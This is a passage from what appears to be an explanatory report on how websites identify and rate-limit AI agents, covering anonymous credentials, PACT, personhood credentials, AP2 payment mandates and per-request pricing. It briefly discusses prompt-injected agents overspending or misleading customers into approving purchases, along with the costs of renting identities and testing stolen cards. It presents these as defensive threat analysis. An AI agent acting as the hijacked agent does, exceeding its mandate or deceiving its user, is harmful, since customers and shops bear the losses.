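Requests from agents that run in the user's own browser, as the Assistant does, are especially hard to sign. If every copy of the browser contained the operator's private key, any user could extract it. If each copy had its own key, the key would identify the user. The operator could instead sign every request on its own servers, but it would then learn more about what its users do online.

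### Cloudflare's answers

Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (16 October 2026) describes a system that keeps checking bots after Cloudflare has verified them. The system tests whether a bot respects robots.txt, a file that lists the pages bots should stay away from, and whether it slows down when a site asks it to with an HTTP 429 error. Cloudflare compares verification to a driving licence, which shows that someone passed a test but not how they will drive afterwards.

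Each bot will get a "trust band", a range that reflects how consistently it has followed these requests, along with the behaviour behind the assessment. Rijo reports that the system already runs inside Cloudflare. The company plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose the lowest band they will accept, but it has not set a date. Until now, Cloudflare has mainly penalised bots by removing them from the list. It removed Perplexity in 2025, saying that the company's crawler did not behave transparently or follow websites' preferences.

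Trust bands encourage operators to protect a good record, and having to reapply makes a bad record harder to escape. But the two tests measure how politely a crawler behaves, so they would not detect a shopping agent that spends more than its customer allowed or writes false reviews. They also cover only the traffic that Cloudflare can attribute to the bot. An operator that behaves perfectly under its own name but sends other requests with a Chrome user-agent string could keep a high band, unless Cloudflare connected the two as it did with Perplexity.

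In early November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) gave site owners new controls over agents that many people share, and a position paper followed a day later. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, explains that customers can now see which personal agents visit, block some of them only on pages with advertisements, and act against a single user of a shared agent. The last control relies on a Hashed User ID, a hash that stands for the user's account with the agent's operator, so the site can block one account without blocking the others.

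This helps the pizza customers, but how much it helps presumably depends on the operator, which knows which customer it is serving. The operator has to assign the hashes honestly and make it hard for an abuser to open another account. An abuser can replace a blocked hash in minutes if accounts are free, but has to spend at least $20 each time if an account costs $20 a month.

Friedman and Resnick's question of how wide an "arena" should be also applies to the hash. Sites could combine their records of a person if the hash were the same everywhere, but a thief blocked by one shop could move on to the next if it differed from site to site. Cloudflare has also proposed anonymous credentials for managing individual users without tracking them.

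Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) sets out four levels of user identity. It also announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which aims to develop open standards that let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for. These standards would fill the gap that Web Bot Auth leaves around delegation, and the coalition plans to take its work to the IETF and other standards bodies. Cloudflare did not name the members, so it is hard to tell whether the operators of the largest agents support the plan.

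### Whether sites bear most of the cost

The same paper lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites and argues that the sites pay for nearly all of them. A shop may lose money when a customer disputes an agent's purchase, and a publisher earns nothing when an agent reads an article without seeing the ads. Cloudflare argues that sites have been able to block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask visitors to switch them off, but that this will stop working when most traffic comes from agents.

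The argument is persuasive for disputed purchases, where the shop may have no record of what the customer told the agent to buy. It is weaker for lost advertising, because the publisher would lose just as much if the agent had identified itself and its user perfectly. Identification would, however, let the publisher block the agent or charge it. Counting problems also doesn't show how serious each one is, and a list of problems for site operators will leave out most of the harm to others, such as honest users whose agents cannot get in and small operators who cannot get approval.

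Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells websites the tools to identify, admit and charge automated visitors. It began accepting signatures as proof of identity for verified bots on 1 July 2025, the same day it opened a trial of a service that charges crawlers for access. A site has to identify a crawler before it can charge it. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that the company also announced wallets and optional identities for agents in August 2026. These products become more valuable as more sites demand identification.

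### One company as gatekeeper

Agent Community considers the signatures a step towards accountable machine traffic, but it objects to the programme built on them, which it calls "centralized and curated". An operator that wants the widely trusted status has to meet the policy and traffic thresholds of one company, Cloudflare. Agent Community accepts this as quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers but considers it gatekeeping for the rest of the web.

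In Cloudflare's favour, the protocol gives it no special role. Operators publish keys on their own domains, any site can check them without Cloudflare's help, and a Google engineer co-wrote the draft. Meunier and Major let each site decide how to treat signed and unsigned visitors. The companion proposal for agent cards also lets third parties maintain their own lists of agents, and Cloudflare's customers will be able to set their own thresholds for trust bands.

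This answers the objection to the protocol better than the objection to the programme. A signature doesn't show whether an operator deserves trust, so someone has to judge that, and a small shop will probably accept the default settings of the company that already filters its traffic. An operator that Cloudflare turns down can still sign its requests and approach each site individually, but Web Bot Auth was meant to make such arrangements unnecessary. Competing lists would reduce the dependence on one company, but small operators would have to submit more applications. If Cloudflare published the evidence behind each trust band, operators could challenge bad ratings, and outsiders could check whether it treats its own customers and partners more leniently than their competitors.

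## Anonymous credentials and proof of personhood

If each customer of a shared agent had a permanent number, shops could block individuals but could also track them. Anonymous credentials are meant to prevent this tracking. They let the holder prove a fact, such as having made fewer than 100 requests today, without revealing who they are or linking one use to the next.

### The rate limit trilemma

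Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that access to websites can be decentralized, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once, a constraint it calls the rate limit trilemma. When no one controls entry, an anonymous visitor who is blocked can return under a new name, as the raters on ERC-8004 can with new wallets. Making visitors accountable then requires them to identify themselves, as operators do when they sign requests. Keeping visitors both anonymous and accountable probably requires someone to make and enforce rules, and Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that does both.

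The trilemma is a rule of thumb, and Cloudflare offers no proof of it. Some systems already achieve a little of all three. For example, the dues in Friedman and Resnick's game deter cheating without an authority or real names, but they burden honest newcomers. So it may be more accurate to say that a system can have all three if honest users accept enough inconvenience, and to ask how much inconvenience each design requires.

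### How Privacy Pass separates issue from use

Privacy Pass began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the anonymous Tor network from repeatedly solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It now handles billions of tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, mostly for services that hide users' internet addresses. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how Privacy Pass could limit requests from an AI agent's customers. An attester vouches for the customer, an issuer signs tokens, the client (here the agent) holds them, and the site accepts them.

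1. The customer logs in to the agent's platform. The platform is the attester, and it allows each customer 100 tokens an hour.
2. The agent picks a random number *k*, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the issuer.
3. The issuer trusts the platform's check, so it signs the disguised number without learning *k*.
4. The agent removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature σ on *k* itself. The pair (*k*, σ) is one token.
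5. The agent hands the shop one token with each request. The shop checks the signature and makes sure that it has never seen *k* before.

In the most widely used version of the disguise, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, gives back the original number. The agent turns *k* into a number *h*, picks a random *r* and sends *b* = *h*·*r*ᵉ. The issuer returns *b*ᵈ, which equals *h*ᵈ·*r*. The agent divides by *r* to get σ = *h*ᵈ, and the shop checks that σᵉ = *h*.

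A small example uses *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 (real values of *N* have more than 600 digits). If *h* = 5 and *r* = 2, the issuer receives 7 and returns 28, and the shop later sees a token with *h* = 5 and σ = 14. If the issuer and the shop compare records to identify the customer, they will find that 7 and 28 fit this token but fit others equally well. With *r* = 4, for example, the same 7 and 28 would have produced a token with *h* = 13 and σ = 7. For any token and any customer, some value of *r* matches the two, so the records don't help identify the customer, however much computing power the issuer and the shop have.

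Privacy Pass hides only the link between the tokens. Cloudflare notes that an internet address, a cookie, an account or the timing of a request can still identify the customer. If the agent runs on its operator's servers, the operator sees every page it visits, so Privacy Pass protects the customer from the shop but not from the operator.

### An agent that misbehaves after its second token

Suppose an agent receives 100 tokens, uses two to browse shoes at an online shop, and then starts using the other 98 to test stolen credit cards there. The shop can refuse a request that looks like an attack, but it can't block the rest of the batch because it can't tell which tokens belong to it. Each token makes the agent look like a new visitor. The issuer could revoke its signing key, but that would also invalidate every honest customer's tokens.

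Two newer designs replace the batch with a single credential. With Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials (ARC), the issuer signs once, and the agent itself derives up to *N* single-use tokens from that signature. The agent can use several tokens at once, and the limit applies separately at each site. But ARC doesn't solve the shop's problem, because a credential with a limit of 100 still allows 98 more requests there and 100 at every other site that accepts it.

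Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) solve this problem. An ACT credential contains a hidden balance, which starts at 100 in this example. To make a request, the agent hands over the credential and proves that the balance is large enough, and the shop returns a new credential with a lower balance. Schlesinger points out in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* that the issuer can revoke a credential by declining to return a new one. If the shop recognises the attack on the third request, it doesn't return a new credential, and the agent loses its remaining credits.

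The agent must prove that it can pay without revealing its balance, because a shop that saw a balance of 98 could recognise the same customer at 97. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the numbers behind it. After two requests the balance is 98, and a third would leave 97. The agent proves that the remaining balance can be written with seven binary digits (97 is 1100001) without revealing them. A negative balance can't be written that way, so the proof would fail.

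Cloudflare measured how much server time each method uses, and the table scales its results to 1,000 requests. VOPRF is a faster way of making single-use tokens that only someone with the issuer's secret key can check.

| | RSA tokens | VOPRF tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable for several requests at once | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Site can cancel what is left | no | no | no | yes |
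| Server time to issue | 2,690 ms | 99 ms | 1.3 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Server time to check | 37 ms | 57 ms | 740 ms | 1,785 ms |

Even ACT, the slowest to check, takes the server less than two milliseconds per request, so computing time is unlikely to decide whether sites adopt it. The ban on simultaneous use is a bigger problem, because an agent comparing prices at twenty shops would have to finish at one before using the same credential at the next. A shop that kept the credential would lock the agent out of the rest.

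Cloudflare suggests combining the two designs. The agent gets an ARC credential that it can use once at each site, and each site exchanges it for an ACT credential of its own. A site can then cut off an agent without affecting its access elsewhere. It can also deduct small amounts from the ACT credential's balance for suspicious requests and wait for a pattern, which is safer than judging an agent on a single request.

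Neither design is decentralized yet. A site needs the issuer's secret key to check an ARC or ACT credential, so only sites behind Cloudflare could accept one that Cloudflare issued. Versions that anyone can check are possible, but they cost more to run. The current designs fit the trilemma because they provide anonymity, and in ACT's case accountability, but leave the keys with one company.

### PACT

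Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are an attempt to get all three. Trouton (2025), of Google, put the idea on the agenda of a World Wide Web Consortium group in December 2025, and engineers sketched the design at a workshop in Cloudflare's London office in May 2026. On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was developing PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

A site can limit abuse without knowing who its visitors are if each visitor must hold something that is hard to get in bulk. Mozilla (2026) gives the example of a VPN, a service that hides its users' internet addresses. Sites often block VPN users because they all seem to come from the same place. But each user pays for a subscription, and an attacker would have to buy a thousand subscriptions to pose as a thousand people.

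Under PACT, the VPN company could be an "Anchor" and give each subscriber's browser a few "Endorsements". When a subscriber first visits a shop, the browser trades an Endorsement for a "Credential" from the shop's "Moderator", which may be the shop itself or a service that many sites share. The Credential works much like ACT. The Moderator raises or lowers its hidden balance as the visitor behaves well or badly, and can refuse to renew the Credential.

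The Moderator chooses which Anchors to trust, but when it receives an Endorsement, it learns only that one of them issued it. If it learned which one, the shop would find out which VPN, bank or dating site the visitor uses, and the combination might identify them. A Moderator that trusts only one Anchor does not provide this protection.

An agent can carry its user's Credentials, in which case the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Alternatively, the agent's operator can be an Anchor and vouch for its agents, and each site decides whether to accept this. Because of this second option, a PACT Credential is not proof of a human, although Cloudflare described the tokens in its announcement as a way to prove that one is "in the loop".

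### What PACT can limit

*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) sets out the technical design behind PACT and gives a formula for the damage one abuser can do. An abuser who holds *E* Endorsements and can make *X* requests with each Credential before the Moderator cuts it off can make *X*·*E* requests in total. With five Endorsements and 20 requests per Credential, that is 100 requests.

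The trilemma reappears in *E*. Each Anchor that a Moderator adds lets in some honest visitors who had no Endorsement before, but it also gives an abuser another Credential to use up. An open system with hundreds of Anchors would be fairer to newcomers but easier to abuse than one with three. The Moderator can instead lower *X* by giving every new Credential a very small balance, though this puts newcomers at a disadvantage. It has to treat all newcomers alike, because favouring those from a strict Anchor would reveal which Anchor they came from. Mozilla accepts that the starting balance will therefore have to suit the weakest Anchor on the list.

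Hiding the Anchors also makes bad ones hard to find. Anyone who steals an Anchor's key can make unlimited Endorsements, and the Moderator would see abuse rise without knowing which Anchor it came from. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports. Computers run by separate parties would combine these into a score for each Anchor without seeing any individual's report. The draft by Schlesinger and colleagues has only a placeholder for the section on this feedback.

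The day after the announcement, the blog rud.is (2026) predicted that a few large issuers would end up deciding whom the web trusts, that people would farm tokens from them, and that the remedy for farming would be to require approved hardware. In 2023 Google proposed a similar scheme, Web Environment Integrity, in which a device would prove to websites that it was running approved software, but later abandoned it. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, rely on the manufacturer to vouch for the device.

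PACT allows an Anchor to endorse only recent iPhones. Each site can choose its Moderator and each Moderator can choose its Anchors, which is better protection than Apple's system offers. However, Moderators that cover more sites see more behaviour and can punish abuse more widely, and Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that this favours large Moderators. Cloudflare is the obvious candidate to become one because it already filters traffic for a large part of the web.

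PACT is also supposed to be optional. A visitor without an Endorsement would solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as now. But Mozilla itself reports that bots solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. If abusers turn to CAPTCHAs once PACT has blocked their other ways in, sites will have good reason to stop accepting CAPTCHAs, and then the proof is no longer optional. Cloudflare proposes a good test for when to stop, though nobody is responsible for applying it: anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web.

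*Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reports that PACT was not yet in operation by the end of July. The architecture exists as an individual draft dated 6 July 2026, which expires on 7 January 2027 unless it is renewed. A companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), defines two ways to prove an Endorsement and three kinds of Credential, and *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) applies the design to bots. The IETF has created a mailing list for the project, but the list does not belong to a working group, so PACT is at an earlier stage than Web Bot Auth.

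### One credential per person

PACT can slow an abuser down, but a shop can't use it to count its customers. Someone with a VPN, a bank account and two email addresses might hold four Endorsements, and could use them to claim four discounts from a shop that offers one per customer.

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter kind of credential in *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer gives each person at most one, after checking something that is hard to duplicate, such as a body or a government document. The credential then produces a different pseudonym for every site, for example by hashing the holder's secret number together with the site's name. A person always gets the same pseudonym at the same site, so the site can limit each person to one discount and enforce bans, but two sites can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to the same person. The issuer can't trace the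 pseudonyms either, even if it works with the sites. These pseudonyms resemble the once-per-person names that Friedman and Resnick had suggested for auction sites.

Under the proposal, a person could also use the credential to show that an agent acts for a real person, without revealing who. This does not make the agent trustworthy, but it stops one person from using a thousand agents to pose as separate customers.

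World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, has built the best-known system of this type. To enrol, a person looks into a spherical camera called an Orb, which photographs their irises and turns the pattern into a code. The system compares this code with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, World adds a public key from the person's phone to its list. The phone can then prove that its key is on the list without revealing which key it is.

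In March 2026 World released a trial version of AgentKit, a set of tools for connecting agents to these credentials. A person registers an agent's wallet, and a site that looks up the wallet gets an anonymous number that stands for that person. All of a person's agents lead to the same number, so a site can allow three free requests per person instead of three per agent. If every site gets the same number, though, sites can compare what a person's agents have been doing, which Adler and colleagues wanted to prevent.

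Recovery is awkward in any system that allows one credential per person. Someone who loses their phone can return to an Orb, which recognises their irises, and replace the old credential. If the replacement produces the same pseudonyms, a theft victim remains subject to every ban the thief incurred. If it produces new ones, a banned user can falsely report a theft and start afresh. That would take one trip to an Orb, which costs more than a new wallet but may still be inexpensive.

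### What a fake person costs

Most websites still rely on a much weaker check, a code sent to a phone number. Vendors sell a way around this check by renting out phone numbers just long enough to receive one code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers presented in *Science* in December 2025, tracks the prices of these rentals for hundreds of platforms in nearly every country.

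In the year to July 2025, one verification cost on average about $4.93 with a Japanese phone number, $3.24 with an Australian one, 26 cents with an American one, 10 cents with a British one and 8 cents with a Russian one. Prices also varied by platform, averaging around 10 cents worldwide for an account on X or Instagram and about a dollar for one on WhatsApp.

These prices matter for PACT because Mozilla lists phone numbers as "naturally scarce". If an Anchor endorsed anyone with a verified American number, and a Moderator took 20 requests to spot an abuser, each abusive request would cost 1.3 cents. Copying a million pages would then cost $13,000, which would discourage someone who wants to do that, but 1.3 cents per request would not discourage someone testing stolen credit cards.

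A false identity that passes an iris check costs more. In May 2023 CoinDesk reported that traders in China were selling World credentials for $30 or less. World said people had been paid to enrol at an Orb while the credential went to a buyer's phone. In 2024 police in Singapore investigated seven people over a suspected trade in World accounts. World has since added a check that compares the user's face with the picture taken at enrolment, so the price may now be higher.

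A $30 credential isn't worth buying for a single $10 discount. But the buyer has a different pseudonym at each shop, and the shops can't link them, so the buyer can collect the same discount at every shop. The buyer breaks even at the third shop and profits from the fourth on.

### Why a rented identity passes

A uniqueness check establishes that the person in front of the Orb hasn't enrolled before. If an attacker pays a thousand people to enrol, all of them pass because they are different people. Their signatures are genuine and each pseudonym at a shop belongs to a different person, but the attacker controls them all. Douceur's central authority can vouch, when it issues identities, that each belongs to a different party, but it can't tell who controls them afterwards.

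Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, tested for personhood without cameras. Everyone who wanted to be counted as a person had to solve puzzles during the same few minutes, so nobody could take the test twice. Douceur had thought such simultaneous testing unrealistic. Idena's version relied on human attention as the scarce resource. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how organisers got around the test by recruiting people to take it, paying them a share of the rewards and keeping control of their accounts.

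Agents make it easier to rent out a proof of personhood. Someone who rents out an account on a site for humans may have to log in or pass a face check whenever the renter needs it. Someone who backs an agent might only have to approve it once, after which it can work day and night for whoever is paying. World could require a face check before every purchase, but then the customer would have to be present each time, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

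The person who rents out their credential still takes a risk. If the renter's agent cheats a shop, the shop bans the pseudonym, and the real person can never buy there. That would deter a regular customer, but an attacker can recruit people in another country who have never heard of the shop and would hardly mind the ban. Buying a credential outright is also risky because the seller can return to an Orb and take it back, but this is less of a problem for a renter who pays by the week.

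### Who is left out, and who decides

World pays people in its own cryptocurrency for enrolling, which attracts those who need the money most and may have little other use for the credential. Brazil's data protection authority barred such payments in January 2025, and that May Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. World says it deletes the iris pictures from the Orb and splits the iris codes among several organisations so that none holds a complete one. That lowers the risk of a leak, but people can't change their irises if the codes leak anyway.

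People who live far from an Orb can't enrol, and issuers that check passports would exclude people who have none. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, partly for this reason and partly so that no single issuer can bar someone from taking part online. An issuer could also give credentials to people who don't exist, and anonymity would make these hard to detect because their proofs look like anyone else's.

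Accepting several issuers would bring back the problem that PACT has with its Anchors. If a shop accepts World, a passport-based credential and a bank's credential, most adults in a rich country could pass as three people. A shop could reasonably tolerate this, because each person could claim only three discounts rather than a thousand, and customers with no Orb nearby could still buy from it. A vote or a welfare payment would need a stricter rule, which would exclude more people.

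## Payment networks: signed permissions and paying instead of identifying

A shop often doesn't need to count its customers, as long as it gets paid and keeps the money. Card networks have made this possible between strangers for decades by checking buyers and sellers in advance and deciding who bears each loss. Google, Visa and Mastercard are now extending such arrangements to purchases by agents. Another approach is to charge a small amount for every request without identifying who makes it.

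### One purchase, from instruction to receipt

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2 records the customer's permission in "mandates", which are signed statements of what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for buying a pair of gold sneakers that cost $199. If the customer doesn't want to be present at the checkout, the purchase works like this:

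1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate names the shoes, the quantity and the shop. The payment mandate names the shop and sets a maximum of $200. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the mandates to the customer, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. This is a screen in a wallet or in the agent's own app, and no language model may run it. Once the mandates are signed, the customer can leave.
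3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed offer with the item, price and returns policy.
4. The agent signs a final version of each mandate. Both contain a hash of the shop's offer, so they are useless for any other basket.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the customer's card. The provider returns a token that stands in for the card in this purchase only.
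6. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, whose payment processor charges the card.
7. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

| Party | What it has to check |
|---|---|
| Trusted surface | The customer has seen and approved the mandates |
| Credential provider, and sometimes the card network | The amount and the payee are within the customer's limits |
| Shop | The basket matches its offer, and the customer allowed this item and this shop |
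| Payment processor | The token belongs to this basket |

The agent never handles the card number. The shop doesn't need the payment mandate, so it normally wouldn't learn that the customer was willing to pay $200, though it might if it processes its own payments.

### What a signed limit can prevent

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the mandates to limit the damage. In the sneaker example, a hijacked agent can do very little because the customer has authorized only one product from one shop, at no more than a dollar above its price. A mandate for any running shoes under $200 would let the agent pay $199 for a pair worth $60. Narrow mandates are safer, but the customer has to do more of the shopping.

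The limits are weaker against an agent that uses the same mandate twice. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing the first one failed, but the operator's own software has to enforce this. Credential providers and card networks may reject duplicates but don't have to. If the customer had allowed two shops and nobody else checked for duplicates, a dishonest operator could use the $200 permission to buy a $199 pair from each.

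Running budgets have the same problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases fit the budget and the fourth exceeds it, although the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

On 1 September 2026, EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, published a draft solution that nobody has to adopt. It proposes "Intent Services", shared records where the companies involved in a payment can look up what the customer allowed and whether the permission is still active. This would make overspending easier to catch, but whoever kept the records could presumably see much of what the customer bought across shops.

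AP2 doesn't cover cases where an agent passes its mandate to another agent, which is where Otsuka and colleagues found existing systems weakest. It also leaves identifying the agent to other protocols.

### How the shop recognises the agent

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* is meant to let a shop check whether an agent is legitimate, acts for a particular authenticated user and has valid instructions from that user. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa first vets agents through its Intelligent Commerce programme and gives each approved agent its own signing key. The agent signs its requests in the same format as Web Bot Auth. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* also describes signatures for recognising the customer and for payment.

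Mastercard (2025) launched Agent Pay in April 2025. It gives agents "agentic tokens", which build on the tokens that already replace card numbers in contactless phone payments. According to Legal Context Protocol, a site that describes several such systems, operators register their agents with Mastercard. A verification code then travels in the ordinary card payment fields, so shops don't have to write new software.

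Mastercard also worked with Google to develop its own record of the customer's permission. *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes three layers of signatures. The credential that ties the customer to a card lasts about a year, the customer's permission to the agent lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's signature on a purchase lasts about five minutes. Someone who copies the purchase signature can do little with it. A thief who steals the agent's key could keep buying within the customer's limits for up to 30 days.

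In Verifiable Intent, software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but descriptions such as colour and size are only for information. AP2's sample mandate lists a product number that includes the size, so the shop's software would detect an order for the wrong size.

A cautious shop would want both Visa's vetting and an AP2 mandate, because they solve different problems. Vetting shows that a known company has approved the agent, but an approved agent can still buy the wrong shoes. A mandate shows what the customer allowed, even if the shop has never heard of the agent.

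### What FIDO has published, and how much is in use

The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords with keys stored on a device. On 28 April 2026, it announced a new working group on agent authentication (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group, according to Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive. FIDO's existing payments group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, is to write specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

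So far the groups seem to have produced plans and explanations rather than standards. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes specifications in development and lists no finished ones. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that of the two contributions, AP2 defines how companies communicate the customer's consent, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it later. *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September that new shopping agents were arriving while FIDO, Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo were still working on their frameworks.

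AI agents have made real purchases, but there is little evidence of how many. ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by a company in the field, reports that Mastercard and the bank Santander completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in March 2026. GFTN's *Agentic Commerce*, a conference programme, dates the first "production-grade" agent transaction on full banking systems to June 2026. These milestones show that the technology works, but not that many people use it. A survey cited by the Decentralized Identity Foundation found that 61% of consumers would trust an agent with purchases under $20, and 39% would trust one with larger amounts.

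GFTN counts at least half a dozen competing protocols, and PYMNTS expects no single one to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026), so shops may have to support several. Supporting several would be easier if the protocols worked together. McConvey reports that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make that possible (*Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

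### Why identity is easier here

A bank has to check who its customers are before it gives them a card, and a shop has to pass checks by its own bank before it can accept one. These banks are the trusted authorities that Douceur found necessary, and they existed long before agents did. Contracts link them through the card network, so a loss can be passed on to whoever is liable under the rules.

The system also makes it hard for shops to start over under a new identity. If a bank closes a shop's account because of fraud, it reports the shop and its owners to Mastercard's MATCH, a shared list that keeps the entry for five years. Other banks check the list before they accept a new shop. A dishonest owner can recruit someone who isn't on the list, but that is harder than creating a new wallet or subdomain.

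An agent can use this identity without having one of its own. If a bank backs the card, the shop doesn't need to know whether the agent has a lasting character or a good record. The card rules bind banks and shops but often leave out the agent's operator, which may have no duties under them if it doesn't also act as a wallet or payment company.

### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

The table shows who usually bears the loss when someone in the United States buys online with a credit card.

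| What went wrong | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used stolen card details | The shop, or the cardholder's bank if it had confirmed the buyer's identity through 3-D Secure |
| The goods never arrived or were not as described | The shop, or the shop's bank if the shop has closed |
| The agent bought something unwanted but within its permission | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return |
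| The agent exceeded its permission | Unsettled |

3-D Secure is an extra step in which the customer's bank asks them to confirm a payment. US law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, and the networks usually waive even that.

But a mistake by the customer's own agent is probably not unauthorised use, which the law defines as use by a person who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. A customer who asked an agent to buy shoes gave it authority and received shoes, even if they were the wrong ones. An agent that was allowed to spend $120 and spent $250 is a harder case, since it had no actual authority for the extra $130 but may have had apparent authority. The word "person" in the definition also fits software badly.

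The new specifications don't settle these cases. AP2 provides evidence for disputes but doesn't specify how to use it to resolve them. Mastercard lists ambiguous liability among the problems that led to Verifiable Intent, but puts dispute resolution outside the specification's scope. PYMNTS points out that disputes now often depend on whether the cardholder authorised a transaction. With agents, they may also depend on what the customer told the agent, how long the permission lasted and whether the purchase stayed within it.

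A signed mandate would still change who wins some disputes. Cloudflare complained that shops have no record of what the customer approved. A mandate gives them one, so a customer could no longer easily deny having ordered the sneakers. The same record helps the customer if the agent overspent, because AP2 requires the credential provider to check the amount before it releases a token. A provider that let a $250 payment through on a $200 mandate would have broken that rule, and it seems reasonable to make it pay.

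The customer is worse off if the agent misled them before they signed. If a hijacked agent proposes an overpriced pair of shoes and the customer approves the purchase without looking closely, every later check succeeds and the signed mandate becomes evidence against the customer.

### What it costs

AP2 and Verifiable Intent are free for anyone to use. Visa's introduction for developers doesn't list a price for vetting an agent. Checking a few signatures takes very little computing time, so the main expenses are probably the operator's approval process and the shop's work to support each protocol.

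The card payment costs much more than the identity checks. Stripe's standard US price for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, or about $6.07 for the $199 sneakers. The shop can absorb this fee on a pair of shoes, but if it charged an agent one cent to read a page, the fixed 30 cents alone would be thirty times the price.

### Charging for each request

In the 1990s, the designers of the web reserved a reply for requesting payment. A website answers with error 404 when it can't find a page, and it can answer with 402, "Payment Required", when it charges for one. Few sites used it, because software had no convenient way to pay.

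Cloudflare's pay per crawl, introduced in July 2025, uses the 402 reply to charge AI crawlers. A site sets a price per request. A crawler that requests a page receives the price and can repeat the request with a line agreeing to pay. Cloudflare then bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site. This works only for crawlers that identify themselves, so the payment is in addition to identification.

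x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, comes closer to payment without a name. The site's 402 reply states a price and the address of a wallet. The agent signs a transfer of that amount, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and sends it with a second request. The site, or a service working for it, checks the transfer, records it on a blockchain and delivers the page. The agent doesn't need an account or a card. AP2 can be combined with x402, so that a customer's mandate limits what the agent pays this way.

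x402 has no chargebacks, so the site avoids the risk of a disputed payment, but the buyer cannot dispute the charge with a bank if the page turns out to be worthless. The agent is also less anonymous than it looks. If it always pays from the same wallet, it leaves a permanent public record of the sites it has paid. It can switch wallets, but someone has to fund the new one, and Xiong and colleagues used such funding trails to group reviewers on ERC-8004.

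### Hashcash and the honest sender

In 1997 the programmer Adam Back proposed hashcash to reduce spam by making senders use a little computing time for each email. Before sending, the sender's computer had to make about a million attempts to solve a puzzle like the one Douceur later analysed. Someone who sends ten emails a day wouldn't notice the delay, but a spammer who sends millions would need many more computers.

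Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton tested the idea in 2004 in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. They calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be if spammers used hijacked home computers and so paid nothing for the work. The answers were similar. They compared them with email records from a large internet provider and found that puzzles that hard would prevent a significant number of honest senders from sending email as before.

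Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006, in *Proof of Work Can Work*, that the scheme can stop spammers without stopping honest senders if senders with a good record get easy puzzles and suspicious ones get hard puzzles. But the recipient then has to recognise each sender, which the puzzles were supposed to make unnecessary.

Hashcash wastes the honest sender's computing time, whereas an agent's payment goes to the website, which can use it to cover the cost of serving agents. The main difficulty remains that a price deters abuse only if it is higher than what the abuser gains from each request, and keeps honest users only if it is lower than what the request is worth to them. No single price can do both if the abuser gains more per request than the honest user does.

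### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose an agent opens ten pages at each of 20 shops and finds the customer's shoes for $10 less. The search takes 200 requests, so the customer would pay up to 5 cents for each. Two kinds of abuser visit the same shops. One copies a million pages and sells the data for $2,000. The other tests stolen credit cards, using one request per card. One card in a hundred works, and a working card is worth $20.

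| | Copying pages | Testing stolen cards |
|---|---|---|
| Abuser's gain per request | 0.2 cents | 20 cents |
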